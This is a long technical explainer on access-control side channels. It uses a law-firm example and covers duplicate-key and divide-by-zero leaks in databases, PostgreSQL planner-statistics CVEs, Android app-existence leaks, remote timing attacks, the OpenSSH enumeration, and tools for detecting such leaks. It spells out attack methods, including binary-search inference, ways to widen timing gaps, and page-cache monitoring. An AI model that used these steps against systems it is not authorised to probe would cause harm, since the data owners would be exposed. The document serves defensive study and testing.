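PostgreSQL added row-level security in version 9.5, long after it began enforcing keys. According to that version's manual, uniqueness and foreign-key checks always bypass row security to preserve data integrity. The manual warns developers about "covert channel" leaks through these checks. Ana's leak is a side channel rather than a covert channel because Ben isn't trying to send her anything. When a row policy applies, PostgreSQL omits the duplicated value from the error message, but this doesn't prevent the leak because Ana typed the name herself.

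PostgreSQL's developers knew about the problem before they released row-level security. Ringer (2013), in *How should row-security affects ON UPDATE RESTRICT / CASCADE ?*, explained that a foreign-key check ran with the rights of the table's owner. If it ran with the rights of the user who made the change, that user might lack access to the other table, and malicious functions could run with the user's rights. But he worried that using the owner's rights would make row-level security very hard to combine with foreign keys. He also noted that another vendor's database ignored row policies during these checks, which let its users probe for data.

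A participant in the same thread raised the problem of a user trying to delete a row that a hidden row in another table refers to. The database can refuse, which reveals that the hidden row exists, or delete the row, which leaves the hidden row referring to one that no longer exists. Another participant voted to enforce referential integrity as if there were no row policy, because he considered integrity more fundamental than per-user policies. PostgreSQL works this way today.

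In a 2013 message on PostgreSQL's mailing list, one developer called the leak through unique keys unavoidable in principle but minor, because an attacker must already know the value or try every possibility. That is a weak defence for client names, email addresses or tax numbers, which an attacker can guess or generate in order. The developer advised using artificial keys, whose values mean nothing, instead of confidential values as unique keys.

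Removing users' right to insert rows also prevents this leak. The manual's longer example, a table modelled on the Unix password file, has two columns whose values must be unique. Ordinary users can't add rows to it, so PostgreSQL rejects their insertions before checking either column for duplicates. Most applications can't remove this right, because their users need to create records.

Web services that create records have the same problem. GitHub returns the validation error `already_exists` when another resource has the same value as one in the request, such as a label name. The error is harmless if the requester can see the other label. If a service returned the same error for hidden records, it would reveal that a record with that value exists, even if it returned 404 to every request to read it.

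### Two records under one key

In the 1980s, database researchers proposed another answer, polyinstantiation, for military systems in which users and data have secrecy levels. It lets the database hold two rows with the same key if their levels differ. When a user inserts a key that already exists at a higher level, the database creates a new row instead of returning an error. Users at the higher level can see both rows.

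The firm could get a similar effect by including both client and lawyer in the primary key. Ana could then add a Harlow matter, and PostgreSQL would give the same response whether or not Ben had one.

The drawback is that the database no longer guarantees one row per client. An invoice that names only Harlow could belong to either row, so the foreign key must also include the lawyer. A report that counts rows will count Harlow twice. If the two rows contain different addresses, someone with access to both has to decide which is right, and Ana can't help because she doesn't know about the other row. Law firms also need to know when two of their lawyers might be acting on opposite sides of a dispute. The duplicate-key error would have prompted Ana to ask, so without it the firm needs another way to find such conflicts.

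How much this matters depends on what the key identifies. If a company hosts records for many unrelated law firms, two firms can each have a client called Harlow, and a key that combines the firm with the client loses nothing useful. But when the key identifies something that all users share, the database has to either accept duplicates or reveal that the name is taken. An artificial key, such as a random number in place of `client`, doesn't avoid this choice if client names must still be unique, because a hidden row can still make an insertion fail.

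### Errors from rows the query never returns

Duplicate keys reveal that a row exists. An error in a calculation can also reveal what the row contains. Microsoft's *Implement Row Level security* warns that an attacker can write a query that divides by zero when a chosen condition is true. Ana might run this query in SQL Server:

```sql
SELECT client FROM matters
WHERE client = 'Harlow' AND 1 / (fee - 50000) > 0;
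```

The policy hides Ben's row, so the query should return nothing. But if the database does the division before it applies the policy, and Ben's fee is exactly 50,000, the query fails with a divide-by-zero error. With any other fee, Ana gets an empty result.

Ana can find the fee faster than by testing one value at a time. She can write an expression that divides by zero whenever the fee is above a chosen amount, and halve the range of possible fees with each query. Twenty queries are enough to find a whole-number fee between 0 and 1,000,000, because they can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, values.

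The older code in this case is the query optimiser, which chooses an efficient order for the steps of a query. It can normally reorder two conditions freely, because the same rows satisfy both in either order. But reordering can change which rows reach the division, and therefore whether an error occurs. This made little difference to security when any user who could query a table could read all of it.

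In a post about SQL Server 2016, Microsoft explains that row-level security is meant for databases where an application controls the queries, and that users who can write their own may be able to infer that filtered data exists. If the application accepts only a client's name from Ana, she can't add a division to the query. Controlling the queries doesn't prevent the duplicate-key leak, though, because Ana can cause that error through an ordinary form for creating a matter.

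Someone with permission to change a policy could also write a filter function that leaks data through a side channel, although Microsoft notes that this would probably require repeated policy changes and either collusion or excessive permissions. Microsoft recommends monitoring for such changes. Redgate's *RLS attack mitigations and summary* is more optimistic about SQL Server's defences, and claims that administrators can avoid or monitor for each type of attack.

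BigQuery is Google's data-analysis service. Google Cloud's *Best practices for row-level security in BigQuery* recommends row-level security only for restrictions within an organisation, not between organisations or for the public. One reason is that billing information can be a side channel. A charge based on how much data a query processed may reflect rows that the query didn't return. An organisation can control which of its own staff see the bills, but it has less control over outsiders.

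### PostgreSQL's LEAKPROOF marking

PostgreSQL avoids the divide-by-zero problem by evaluating the policy for each row before any condition or function from the user's query, according to Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual. Ana's division never runs on Ben's row, so it can't fail there.

The rule also stops a more direct attack. PostgreSQL users can write their own functions, and Ana could write one called `show` that prints its argument and returns true. If PostgreSQL ran `show(fee)` on every row before it applied the policy, Ana would see all the fees, even though the query returned only her own matters.

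Evaluating the policy first can be slow. Suppose the table has ten million rows and Ana searches for a single client. An index could find the name almost at once, but using it means comparing names before the policy has removed the hidden rows. PostgreSQL therefore lets its planner (the query optimiser) run functions marked LEAKPROOF before the policy. These functions reveal nothing about their arguments except through the value they return.

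A function that fails for some arguments and not others, such as division, doesn't qualify as leakproof. An equality test on two numbers does, because it never fails and the policy then discards any hidden row that matched. PostgreSQL doesn't verify that a function marked leakproof is safe. Only superusers, who can bypass row policies anyway, can apply the marking, so the protection depends on their judgement about each function. If they leave a safe function unmarked, queries that use it may be unable to use an index.

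Row policies don't cover everything users can add to a database. The PostgreSQL wiki's design notes, *Row security*, list the foreign-key side channel and several other leaks. For example, a user allowed to create triggers, which are functions that run automatically when data changes, could write one that receives protected data when the database enforces a foreign key.

### Planner statistics

The LEAKPROOF rule controls what happens when a query runs, but PostgreSQL also reads data while planning the query. It regularly samples each table and stores statistics, including the most common values in each column. To estimate how many rows will satisfy a condition, the planner applies the condition to those stored values.

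PostgreSQL also lets users define operators, which are functions written as symbols. Ana could define one that prints its arguments and use it in a condition on `fee`. The planner would then call her function on the stored values, printing them before the query read any rows.

In 2017, PostgreSQL's developers fixed an earlier version of this flaw, CVE-2017-7484. The planner had not checked whether the user was allowed to read the column, so the attack worked even on tables the user couldn't query. After the fix, the planner applied an operator to the statistics only if the user had permission to read the column or the operator's function was leakproof.

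That test did not account for row-level security, which PostgreSQL had introduced the year before. Ana has permission to read the `fee` column because she needs it for her own matters, so she passed the new check even though the stored values could come from Ben's rows. According to Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security Footguns*, this second flaw, CVE-2019-10130, affected versions 9.5 to 11 until the developers released patches in May 2019. The planner now uses only leakproof functions on the statistics when a row policy applies.

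The developers had to address the problem again in August 2025 (CVE-2025-8713). Their earlier fixes were meant to prevent this type of attack, but the checks didn't cover views, which are stored queries that act like tables, or tables divided into partitions. Users could still reach hidden values through either one.

In all three flaws, the statistics code made queries fast, as designed, but it read data without applying a newer restriction. Each time, the developers had to find another place where it did this. The planner still needs statistics about the whole table, so its row estimates, which a user can display with the `EXPLAIN` command, can still reflect hidden rows.

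### Finding out which apps are on a phone

The same conflict between old lookups and new restrictions arose on Android phones. The apps on a phone can reveal its owner's religion, sexuality or health. Until 2020, any app could list the other apps installed. Android 11 then required most apps to declare which others they need to see. If an app queries Android's package manager about an app it isn't allowed to see, it gets the same "name not found" exception as if that app weren't installed.

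But other Android services also accept app names, and they run with wider access than the app that calls them. For example, when an app asks the USB service for access to a device, it supplies its own name, and the service looks up that name to catch any app posing as another. The service used to report that the name did not match the caller's user ID if it belonged to a different app, and "not found" if no app had it. An app could therefore submit the name of a dating app and learn from the message whether the owner had installed it.

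This identity check was older than the Android 11 restriction. Before the restriction, every app could list the others, so the check's two messages revealed nothing new. They became a leak only when Google decided that the list should be private. Google fixed the leak by reporting "not found" in both cases.

Google's Android security bulletin for January 2021 includes a similar flaw, CVE-2021-0321, in the activity manager, which starts and stops apps. Some of its functions accept an app's name and require a special permission, DUMP, if the caller asks about another app. An observer could use this check to find out whether an app was installed. The corrected code requires the permission whether the name belongs to another app or no such app exists, so an ordinary app gets the same security exception in either case. Google's fix to the USB service instead made forbidden apps look missing.

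## What can response time reveal when the error is the same?

Suppose the law firm changes its web service so that a request for a colleague's matter returns the same 404 as a request for an unused number. The handler still checks the owner only if the record exists, so a 404 for a colleague's matter takes slightly longer. A lawyer who can measure the difference can still find out which matters exist.

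### Why the same error can take different times

Comparing two names takes well under a microsecond (a millionth of a second), but other steps take longer. If the firm keeps the owners' names in a separate table, the handler makes an extra database read when the requested matter exists. It may also write to a security log when a lawyer asks for someone else's matter, but not when the number is unused.

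Caches also affect response time. A database keeps recently used records in memory, which is faster to read than disk. If Ana requests a matter that Ben opened a minute ago, her 404 may arrive sooner than for one nobody has opened in months. She could then learn which matters Ben is working on, whereas the old 403 revealed only that they existed. But her own request also loads the record into memory, so a second request may not show the difference.

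Login pages can have a much larger gap. *Time Trial* (Mayer and Sandin, 2014) describes a login that returns "Username or Password incorrect" whether the username or the password is wrong, but verifies the password only if the username exists. Servers normally store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is hard to reverse. Developers choose slow hash functions to slow down guessing by anyone who steals the hashes. If the server computes a hash only for real usernames, it takes noticeably longer to reject a wrong password than an unknown username.

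### OpenSSH's dummy password

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, computed a hash even for usernames that didn't exist, but this did not make the times equal. Harari (2016), in *User Enumeration using Open SSHD (<=Latest version)*, showed how an attacker could tell real usernames from invented ones:

1. The attacker sends a username with a very long password, of about 10 kilobytes.
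2. If the user doesn't exist, the server hashes the password with settings from a dummy account in its source code, which uses an algorithm based on the Blowfish cipher.
3. If the user exists, the server uses the algorithm for that user's stored password, which on many systems was based on SHA-256 or SHA-512.
4. The server rejects the login in both cases, but takes longer if the user exists.

The SHA-based algorithms process the whole password thousands of times, while the Blowfish-based one ignores everything after the first 72 bytes, so an attacker can widen the timing gap by sending a longer password. Harari also pointed out that servers often put timestamps in their network packets, which an attacker can use to measure the server's processing time without the network delay.

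Debian's *CVE-2016-6210* lists the flaw as affecting OpenSSH versions before 7.3. The dummy hash was presumably meant to hide which users didn't exist, but it worked only if real accounts used an equally slow algorithm. Administrators choose that algorithm, so OpenSSH's developers could not rely on one dummy hash to match every system.

### When reporting an error makes the difference

Developers of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, have repeatedly removed one difference between errors, and researchers have then found another. In an older mode of TLS, each message carries a code that detects tampering and some padding to fill the last block. *STACCO* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2017) recounts that attackers could once decrypt messages by altering them and watching for padding errors. Developers responded by returning the same error for bad padding and a bad code. Researchers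 then found that servers replied sooner when the padding was wrong, because they skipped the code check. Developers made servers always do the check, but almost ten years later the Lucky Thirteen attack exploited a smaller timing difference, caused by the number of hash calls.

Xiao and colleagues found that error reporting could also create a difference. At the start of some TLS connections, the client puts a secret in a prescribed format and encrypts it with the server's public RSA key. If the server decrypts a message and finds the wrong format, it continues with a random value so that the client can't tell what went wrong. But in OpenSSL 1.0.2j, a widely used TLS library, the function that checked the format called an error-reporting routine, `RSAerr()`, when the check failed, and its caller then called `RSAerr()` again. A correctly formatted message caused neither call.

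The observer in this attack was the operating system. The server ran in an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors prevent even the system's kernel from reading. A malicious kernel can still block individual pages of code and record when the program tries to use them. Xiao and colleagues recorded visits to the pages that contained the format check and the error routine, and could tell from the pattern whether the format was correct. They recovered a secret encrypted with a 4,096-bit key by sending 57,286 altered messages over about an hour and a half.

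The attack shows that a developer can return the same error to the client and still create a difference by recording the real reason internally. It tracked which code ran, so it doesn't show whether a remote client could detect the extra error calls by timing them. Xiao and colleagues proposed removing both calls, because OpenSSL would report an error later anyway. In GnuTLS, another library, the leak came from a function that added a delay to defeat Lucky Thirteen. The function did its dummy work only if the padding was correct, so the kernel could tell good padding from bad by observing whether that work ran.

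### How many measurements an observer needs

A remote observer has to detect the difference despite random variation in response times. Suppose the observer makes n requests for a name known to be missing and n for the name in question, then compares the average times. Let s be the standard deviation of a single response time (a measure of how widely the times vary), and d the true difference in average response time between the two names. The measured difference varies randomly around d with a standard deviation of s√(2/n).

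The observer concludes that the times differ only if the averages are more than z₁ of these standard deviations apart. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, counting differences in either direction. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, d must exceed that threshold by another z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations. This gives

d = (z₁ + z₂) s √(2/n), and therefore n = 2((z₁ + z₂)s/d)².

If s is 1 ms and d is 0.1 ms, n is about 1,570. At a hundred requests a second, the observer can collect both sets in about half a minute. If d were 1 ms, the observer would need only about 16 requests per name, because n is proportional to the square of s/d.

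Adding a random delay to every response slows the observer down but doesn't close the channel, because it leaves d unchanged. A delay spread evenly between 0 and 10 ms has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 10²/12, or about 8.3 ms². The variances of independent delays add up, so s² rises from 1 to 9.3 ms² and n rises to about 14,650. The observer then needs about five minutes instead of half a minute, while every legitimate request takes 5 ms longer on average. Raising n a hundredfold would require random delays of up to about 34 ms. Holding every response until a fixed deadline could instead remove the timing difference.

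Searching for many names takes longer still. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 10,000 guesses are real names. With a 5% false-positive rate, the observer would find about 80 of them but also flag 495 missing names. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would take about 3,400 measurements per name, or about four days for the whole search at a hundred requests a second. With different error codes, the same search took less than two minutes. Making the errors identical is therefore worthwhile even if a small timing difference remains.

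The formula assumes that:

- measurements are independent, and conditions stay the same throughout
- response times vary equally for both names
- the averages approximately follow a normal distribution
- the observer can repeat the request without changing the answer or its timing, which fails if the first request loads a record into a cache

### Measuring small differences over a network

Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, measured how small a difference in response time an attacker could detect. They reported detecting differences of 15 to 100 microseconds (µs) across the internet and as little as 100 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) on a local network. In their experiments, a client asked a server to wait for a set time before replying, which let them check each estimate against the true delay.

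Crosby and colleagues could reliably detect response-time differences of 200 ns on a local network and 30 µs over the internet with 1,000 measurements. About 2,000 measurements were enough to detect a 100 ns difference locally, with rates of false positives and missed differences both below 5%. Distance offered little protection. In one set of internet measurements, the computer with the least noise was on another continent.

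They also found that averages were a poor way to compare response times. A few packets arrive very late, which heavily skews the distribution and makes the average unstable. The fastest few per cent of responses were much more consistent, although the single fastest was not the best guide. Their most accurate method, the box test, compares ranges of these fast responses. An attacker who uses it may need far fewer measurements than the formula suggests.

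The main experiments used a server that did nothing else, although Crosby and colleagues estimated that a busy web server would add only about 1 µs of noise, compared with 20 µs from the internet. They also used the known answers to choose the best settings for the box test, whereas a real attacker would have to work out those settings on a similar machine.

### Comparing the order of two responses

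An attacker can avoid most network noise by comparing the order in which two responses arrive instead of measuring how long each takes. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues (2020) sent two requests together, one with a known processing time and one they wanted to test, and checked which response came back first.

The method relies on HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that lets a server work on several requests from one connection at once. The attacker puts both requests in a single network packet, so any delay on the way affects them equally. The server processes them in parallel and sends each response as soon as it is ready. The responses carry sequence numbers, so the attacker can tell which one the server sent first even if the network delays them on the way back.

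The server has to decrypt one request before the other, which gives the first a small head start. Van Goethem and colleagues compensated by adding about 40 unnecessary parameters to the first request, so the server took a little longer to read it. Identical requests then finished in either order, and a consistent imbalance in the finishing order revealed a difference in processing time.

They tested the method on servers that waited for a set time, and compared it with ordinary timing by the box test. The table gives the average number of requests, or pairs of requests for the concurrent method, needed for 95% accuracy. A dash means 100,000 were not enough on at least one server.

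| Method and location | 100 ns | 1 µs | 10 µs | 50 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timing, within Europe | – | – | 23,220 | 333 |
| Ordinary timing, Europe to eastern US | – | – | – | 4,492 |
| Ordinary timing, local network | – | 3,052 | 126 | 20 |
| Ordinary timing, same computer | – | 856 | 20 | 14 |
| Concurrent pairs over the internet | 39,342 | 466 | 11 | 6 |

The formula can greatly overestimate the number of requests needed. Response times on the European connection had a standard deviation of 1.03 ms, so the formula gives about 13,300 requests in total to detect a difference of 50 µs, while the box test needed 333. The same-computer results matter for sandboxes because a confined program that sends requests to a service on its own machine has no network noise to overcome.

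Van Goethem and colleagues also used the method against HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws to companies. Searches of a company's private reports took longer if they found a match. If a manager at the company visited a malicious web page, the page could make the manager's browser send searches under the manager's login. The page couldn't read the results, but timing fewer than 20 pairs of requests showed whether a keyword appeared in any report. Other people had told HackerOne about the timing difference, but Van Goethem and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a feasible attack. HackerOne responded by requiring a secret token with each search, which stopped other websites from sending searches.

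The concurrent method works only if the two requests arrive together, the server processes them at the same time, and the order of the responses reflects which finished first. Many websites use an intermediary that forwards requests to the main server separately, which can bring back some of the noise. The order reveals only which request was slower, so the attacker also needs a suitable request for comparison.

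Van Goethem and colleagues suggested that servers add a random delay of up to about 3.5 ms to requests that arrive together. This would restore roughly the 1 ms of noise found on the European connection and force the attacker to return to ordinary timing measurements, which could still detect a difference of 10 µs.

### Watching the page cache

A program on the same computer may be able to observe others without a clock or a refused request. Operating systems keep recently used parts of files in memory, in a page cache that all programs share. On Linux, a program could call `mincore()` to check whether a particular 4-kilobyte page of a file was in the cache, even if another program had put it there. Gruss, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Page Cache Attacks*, used this to monitor other programs:

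1. The attacker chooses a page from a file it is allowed to read, such as a software library that the other program also uses.
2. It reads enough other data to push that page out of the cache.
3. It calls `mincore()` repeatedly until the page returns, which shows that another program has used it.

Each check took about 2 µs, but evicting pages was slower and limited the attack to 6.7 observations a second on Linux. The attack also worked between sandboxes that shared files.

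Suppose the contractor's program gets the same error for every path in `clients`, but can read the libraries of the lawyers' word processor. It could detect when a lawyer prints a document by monitoring the page that contains the printing code. Hiding the client files wouldn't prevent this, because the program never requests them. On Linux, it couldn't monitor the client files themselves, because the attack requires read permission for the monitored file.

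Microsoft and the Linux security team both told Gruss and colleagues they would fix the problem. Since version 5.2, released in 2019, Linux gives a program accurate answers from `mincore()` only for files that the program owns or could write to. For other files, `mincore()` reports that every page is in memory. A program can still tell whether a page was in memory by timing a read, because reading from memory is faster than reading from disk. But each read puts the page in the cache, so the program must push it out before measuring again.

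## How are these leaks detected?

Testers find these leaks by comparing responses, because each response may be correct by itself.

### Comparing two copies of a system

The most direct test applies the definition of noninterference. Suppose the law firm wants to know whether its web service reveals Ben's matters to Ana. A tester could take these steps:

1. List the facts Ana is not entitled to learn, such as whether Ben acts for Harlow.
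2. Make two copies of the service from the same backup, and add a Harlow matter for Ben to only one of them.
3. Log in to both copies as Ana and send the same requests in the same order.
4. Record the status code, headers, body and response time of each reply, along with any side effects Ana could notice later. For example, if Ben's matter took number 413, the next matter Ana creates will be number 414 in one copy and 413 in the other.
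5. Compare the two records.
6. Restore both copies and repeat the test to rule out chance.

Some parts of a response, such as the date or a request identifier, change every time. The tester can find these parts by first comparing responses from two identical copies of the system, and can then ignore them. The tester should ignore as little as possible, because skipping the whole body to avoid a timestamp would also hide any difference between error messages.

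A few repetitions are enough to rule out random errors. If 1% of requests fail at random, the chance that the copy with the Harlow matter fails while the other succeeds is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance of this happening three times in a row is about one in a million. Response times vary with every request, so detecting a timing leak takes many more repetitions and a statistical test.

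Testing one system with two names, one for a forbidden record and one for a missing record, is often easier. However, this changes the request as well as the protected state, so the responses may differ only because the service repeats the requested name in its error message, which reveals nothing. This shortcut also misses leaks through requests that never mention the record, such as the matter number in step 4.

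### Why tests that look for crashes miss these leaks

A fuzzer is a program that generates many test inputs and checks for signs of a fault. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026), in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, explain that fuzzers for web APIs mostly look for server errors, which usually have status code 500. Researchers also tend to compare these fuzzers by how many such errors they find and how much of the API's code they run.

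A fuzzer of this kind could request Ben's matter and an unused number, run every line of the handler, and report nothing, because neither 403 nor 404 indicates a crash. Some fuzzers also check responses against the API's published description, but the leaky service passes that check if the description lists both codes. Many fuzzers also can't log in as different users, so they may never receive a 403 for another user's record.

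A fuzzer also needs a way to decide whether a response is right, which Sahin and colleagues call one of the major challenges in software testing. They have never encountered a web API with a formal description of its access policy, so a fuzzer usually can't look up whether Ana should receive a record. Comparing responses partly avoids this problem, because the tester only needs to know that Ana should get the same response in both cases, not whether it should be 403 or 404.

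### EvoMaster's existence test

Sahin and colleagues added an existence test to EvoMaster, an open-source fuzzer for web APIs. It needs logins for at least two users and an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of the API's endpoints (combinations of an address and a method such as GET or DELETE). The test runs after the fuzzer has finished and reuses the requests it saved. For each GET endpoint, EvoMaster takes these steps:

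1. It looks for one saved test in which a request to the endpoint returned 403 and another in which it returned 404. The two requests can come from different users.
2. It copies both tests and removes everything after the 403 or 404. It keeps the earlier requests because they may have created the record.
3. It joins the copies into one test, runs it, and checks that the 403 and 404 recur. This is necessary because the first half may change data that the second half relies on.
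4. If a logged-in user received the 404, it requests the parent resource as the same user, provided the API has a GET endpoint for one.

The last step is meant to exclude a legitimate 404. Suppose the firm's service keeps notes at addresses such as `/matters/77/notes`. If Ana owns matter 77, she is entitled to learn that it has no notes. EvoMaster therefore reports a leak only if her request for the parent, `/matters/77`, also fails. If that request succeeds, EvoMaster treats the result as inconclusive.

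EvoMaster rarely produced the 403 responses that the test needs, so Sahin and colleagues added a preparatory step in which EvoMaster finds a request that succeeded for one user and repeats it as another. It skips endpoints that never returned 401, since they probably don't require a login.

Sahin and colleagues first tried EvoMaster on nine small APIs they had written, each with a different type of seeded fault. It found every fault, including the existence leak, in all ten one-minute runs. They then did ten one-hour runs on eight APIs that other developers had made deliberately vulnerable for teaching and research. EvoMaster found an average of 1.0 existence leaks per run in one API, *capital*, and 0.3 in another, Damn Vulnerable RESTaurant.

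An average of 0.3 means three findings in ten runs, so at least seven of the one-hour runs missed the leak. If each run has a 30% chance of finding it, a tester needs nine runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The fuzzer may miss some faults because *capital* and some other APIs let users change their login details, so it could change a password during a run and lock itself out.

The third trial used 36 existing APIs, with 1,487 endpoints and about 657,000 lines of code. EvoMaster found existence leaks in only one, *proxyprint*, with an average of 2.0 per run. Across all 36 APIs, it found an average of 588 endpoints per run that returned a 500 error.

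### What the rarity of findings shows

Only 15 of the 36 APIs required authentication, and an API without it has no access policy to violate. One leaky API in 15 is about 7%. But even if the 15 were a random sample and the test never missed a leak, a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 32%. Neither assumption holds. Researchers assembled the collection for testing fuzzers, and EvoMaster could miss leaks in several ways:

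- **Unreached code.** *familie-ba-sak*, which handles child benefit cases in Norway, has 183 endpoints. EvoMaster got a successful response from about half of them. An endpoint that never succeeds for any user gives it no request to repeat as somebody else.
- **Other status codes.** In five APIs, EvoMaster found endpoints that returned 401 to a logged-in user where Sahin and colleagues expected 403. A service that returns 401 for forbidden records and 404 for missing ones leaks the same information, but the test looks only for 403 and 404.
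- **Errors labelled as successes.** One endpoint in *familie-ba-sak* returned 200, the code for success, with a message that it had found no active identity for the person. The existence test would not notice if the message changed when there was one.

The check on the parent resource could also cause EvoMaster to miss real leaks. Suppose Ana can request `/matters` to list her own matters. She gets 403 for Ben's matter and 404 for an unused number, so the service leaks which matters exist. But because her request for `/matters` succeeds, EvoMaster would treat the result as inconclusive under the rule as Sahin and colleagues describe it. Many web APIs have lists like this, and a successful request for one doesn't show that the user is allowed to know about everyone's records.

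False alarms are also possible, because the server may have sent the 403 and the 404 to different users. In an example from Sahin and colleagues, user BAR creates resource 12, user FOO gets 403 for it, and BAR gets 404 for the missing resource 339. This is a leak only if FOO would also get 404 for resource 339, which a tester can check by requesting it as FOO. For a missing object, Amazon S3 can return 404 to a user who may list the bucket and 403 to one who may not, without revealing protected information to either.

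The trials therefore show that the leak occurs in at least one existing API and that a fuzzer can find it automatically, but not how common it is. EvoMaster's whole set of security tests added a median of less than 14 seconds per API after the hour of fuzzing, although *proxyprint* took almost 39 minutes.

### AuthProbe's low rating

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that logs in as two or more users and requests a list of each one's records from the API. The lists show which records exist and who owns them, so the scanner can choose the two records to compare instead of searching for them among saved tests. Its existence probe compares the status codes for a record that the user may not read and one that doesn't exist, and reports a leak if the first is 403 and the second is 404.

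Barach designed AuthProbe to run whenever developers build a new version of their software. It rates each finding as informational, low, medium, high or critical, and by default it stops the build only for high and critical findings. AuthProbe rates an existence leak as low, so the leak doesn't stop the build unless the developers lower the threshold.

This default can make a partial repair look complete. Suppose the firm's first version returns any matter to any lawyer. AuthProbe rates this as high and stops the build. A developer then adds an ownership check that returns 403, which protects the contents but creates the existence leak. The build now passes, but Ana can still find out which matter numbers are in use.

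The low rating is reasonable for an API whose record numbers mean nothing to the user, but not for one that uses client names or email addresses. Lowering the threshold to catch the leak will also stop builds for every medium finding, such as sequential record numbers.

Barach tested AuthProbe on two small recruitment services. The vulnerable one had no ownership check, so it returned other users' records, and AuthProbe reported seven high-severity findings and one medium-severity finding. The hardened service returned 404 for both forbidden and missing records, and AuthProbe reported nothing. The probe raised no false alarm on the hardened service, but neither service had the existence leak, so the trial doesn't show whether the probe can detect it. Testing that would require a third service whose ownership check returns 403 for forbidden records.

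### Searching for differences in resource use

When the error codes match, a tester can look for requests that make the program do different amounts of work. *DifFuzz* (2018) describes a fuzzer that does this for Java programs. The tester marks each input as public or secret. DifFuzz then runs two copies of the program with the same public input but different secrets, and compares their running time, memory use, or response size.

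Let c(x, y) be the cost of running the program with public input x and secret y. DifFuzz searches for an x and two secrets, y₁ and y₂, that make

|c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)|

as large as possible. It also records which parts of the program each input reaches, so it can explore new code while it looks for larger differences.

For a login page, x would be the username and password that an attacker submits, and y would be the server's list of accounts. If the server hashes passwords only for real users, DifFuzz could find the difference by trying a username that appears in one list but not the other. In searching for the largest difference, it might also lengthen the password, which is how an attacker widened the gap in OpenSSH.

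DifFuzz measures programs as they run, so each difference it reports actually occurred. According to *DifFuzz*, the tool gives no false alarms if the tester sets up the test meaningfully, but it can't prove that a program has no leaks. The setup includes dividing the inputs into public and secret. If the tester marks the list of accounts as public, DifFuzz will give both copies the same list and will never detect that the program leaks it.

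Themis, another tool for Java, analyses the code without running it. Qian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes*, survey both tools. Themis checks for bounded noninterference, which allows a small difference in cost. For a chosen limit ε, it tries to prove that

|c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)| ≤ ε for every x, y₁ and y₂.

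Setting ε to zero requires the compared runs to use exactly the same amount of resources, which few useful programs achieve. A higher limit avoids reports about differences too small for an observer to measure. But an observer who can repeat a request can measure smaller differences, since halving the difference only quadruples the number of measurements needed. The tester therefore has to choose ε based on how many requests an observer could send.

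A proof from Themis covers every input, including those a fuzzer would never try, but it holds only within the tool's model of resource use. If the model assigns the same time to reading a record from memory and from disk, Themis can't detect a leak through the cache. Static analysis can also raise false alarms, because a tool may be unable to prove that a program stays within a limit, even when it does. The developers of both tools reported previously unknown leaks in widely used Java software.

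### Statistical tests of response time

Other tools measure elapsed time, without a model of how long each operation takes. In *Dude, is my code constant time?*, Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2016) introduced dudect, a tool written in about 300 lines of C, and used it to find several cryptographic programs whose running time varied with their input.

According to CRoCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, dudect runs the code on two classes of secret input and records how long each run takes. It then checks whether the two sets of times differ by more than chance would explain. One option is Welch's t-test, which compares the averages. If the classes have average times m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ measurements, then

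t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

A value far from zero indicates a leak. CRoCS also describes a version that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and can detect a difference in shape even if the averages match.

In dudect's documentation, Reparaz and colleagues give the example of `memcmp()`, a standard C function that compares two pieces of memory. A program that checks passwords with it can take longer when more of the first characters are correct. After 370,000 measurements, dudect calculated a t value of 1,271. Reparaz and colleagues consider any value above 5 very likely to indicate a leak.

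The firm could use the same method on its 404 responses, with requests for colleagues' matters as one class and requests for unused numbers as the other. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 ms and both standard deviations are 1 ms. The expected value of t reaches 5 after 2 × (5 × 1/0.1)², or 5,000, measurements in each class. This is about three times the 1,570 in the earlier example because a threshold of 5 is much stricter than 1.96. The tester should alternate between the classes, since otherwise a server that slows down halfway through could create a difference unrelated to the records.

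Irregular noise can still mislead a test with a fixed threshold. RTLF, which Dunsche and colleagues presented in 2024, instead sets its threshold from the measurements. It repeatedly resamples the recorded times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, and more measurements allow RTLF to detect smaller leaks at that rate.

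Dunsche and colleagues used RTLF to test 823 versions of eleven TLS libraries for known timing attacks, including Lucky Thirteen. Most of the libraries had been vulnerable to at least one attack for a long time, and the researchers found seven vulnerabilities when they studied the newest versions more closely. Developers of these libraries had known about such attacks for years, so without measurements, a programmer's belief that two error paths take the same time is weak evidence that they do.

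### Testing containers for interference

In 2023, Liu, Gong and Fonseca presented KIT, which tests for leaks between containers. A container is a group of programs that share the computer's kernel but have their own view of its resources, which Linux provides through namespaces. KIT runs a program in one container and records the results of its system calls. It then runs the program again after another program has been active in a second container, and compares the two sets of results, which should match if isolation works.

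This comparison applies Goguen and Meseguer's definition, since the run without the second container corresponds to a sequence with that container's commands purged. The results can include error codes, so KIT's method can detect a call that succeeds in one run and fails in the other, even if neither run crashes.

KIT tests only pairs of programs in which one changes kernel data that the other reads, because interference requires such a connection and trying every pair would take too long. Liu, Gong and Fonseca found nine faults in Linux kernel 5.13 and reported that six had been confirmed. All nine were logic errors that tests for crashes or memory errors would probably miss.

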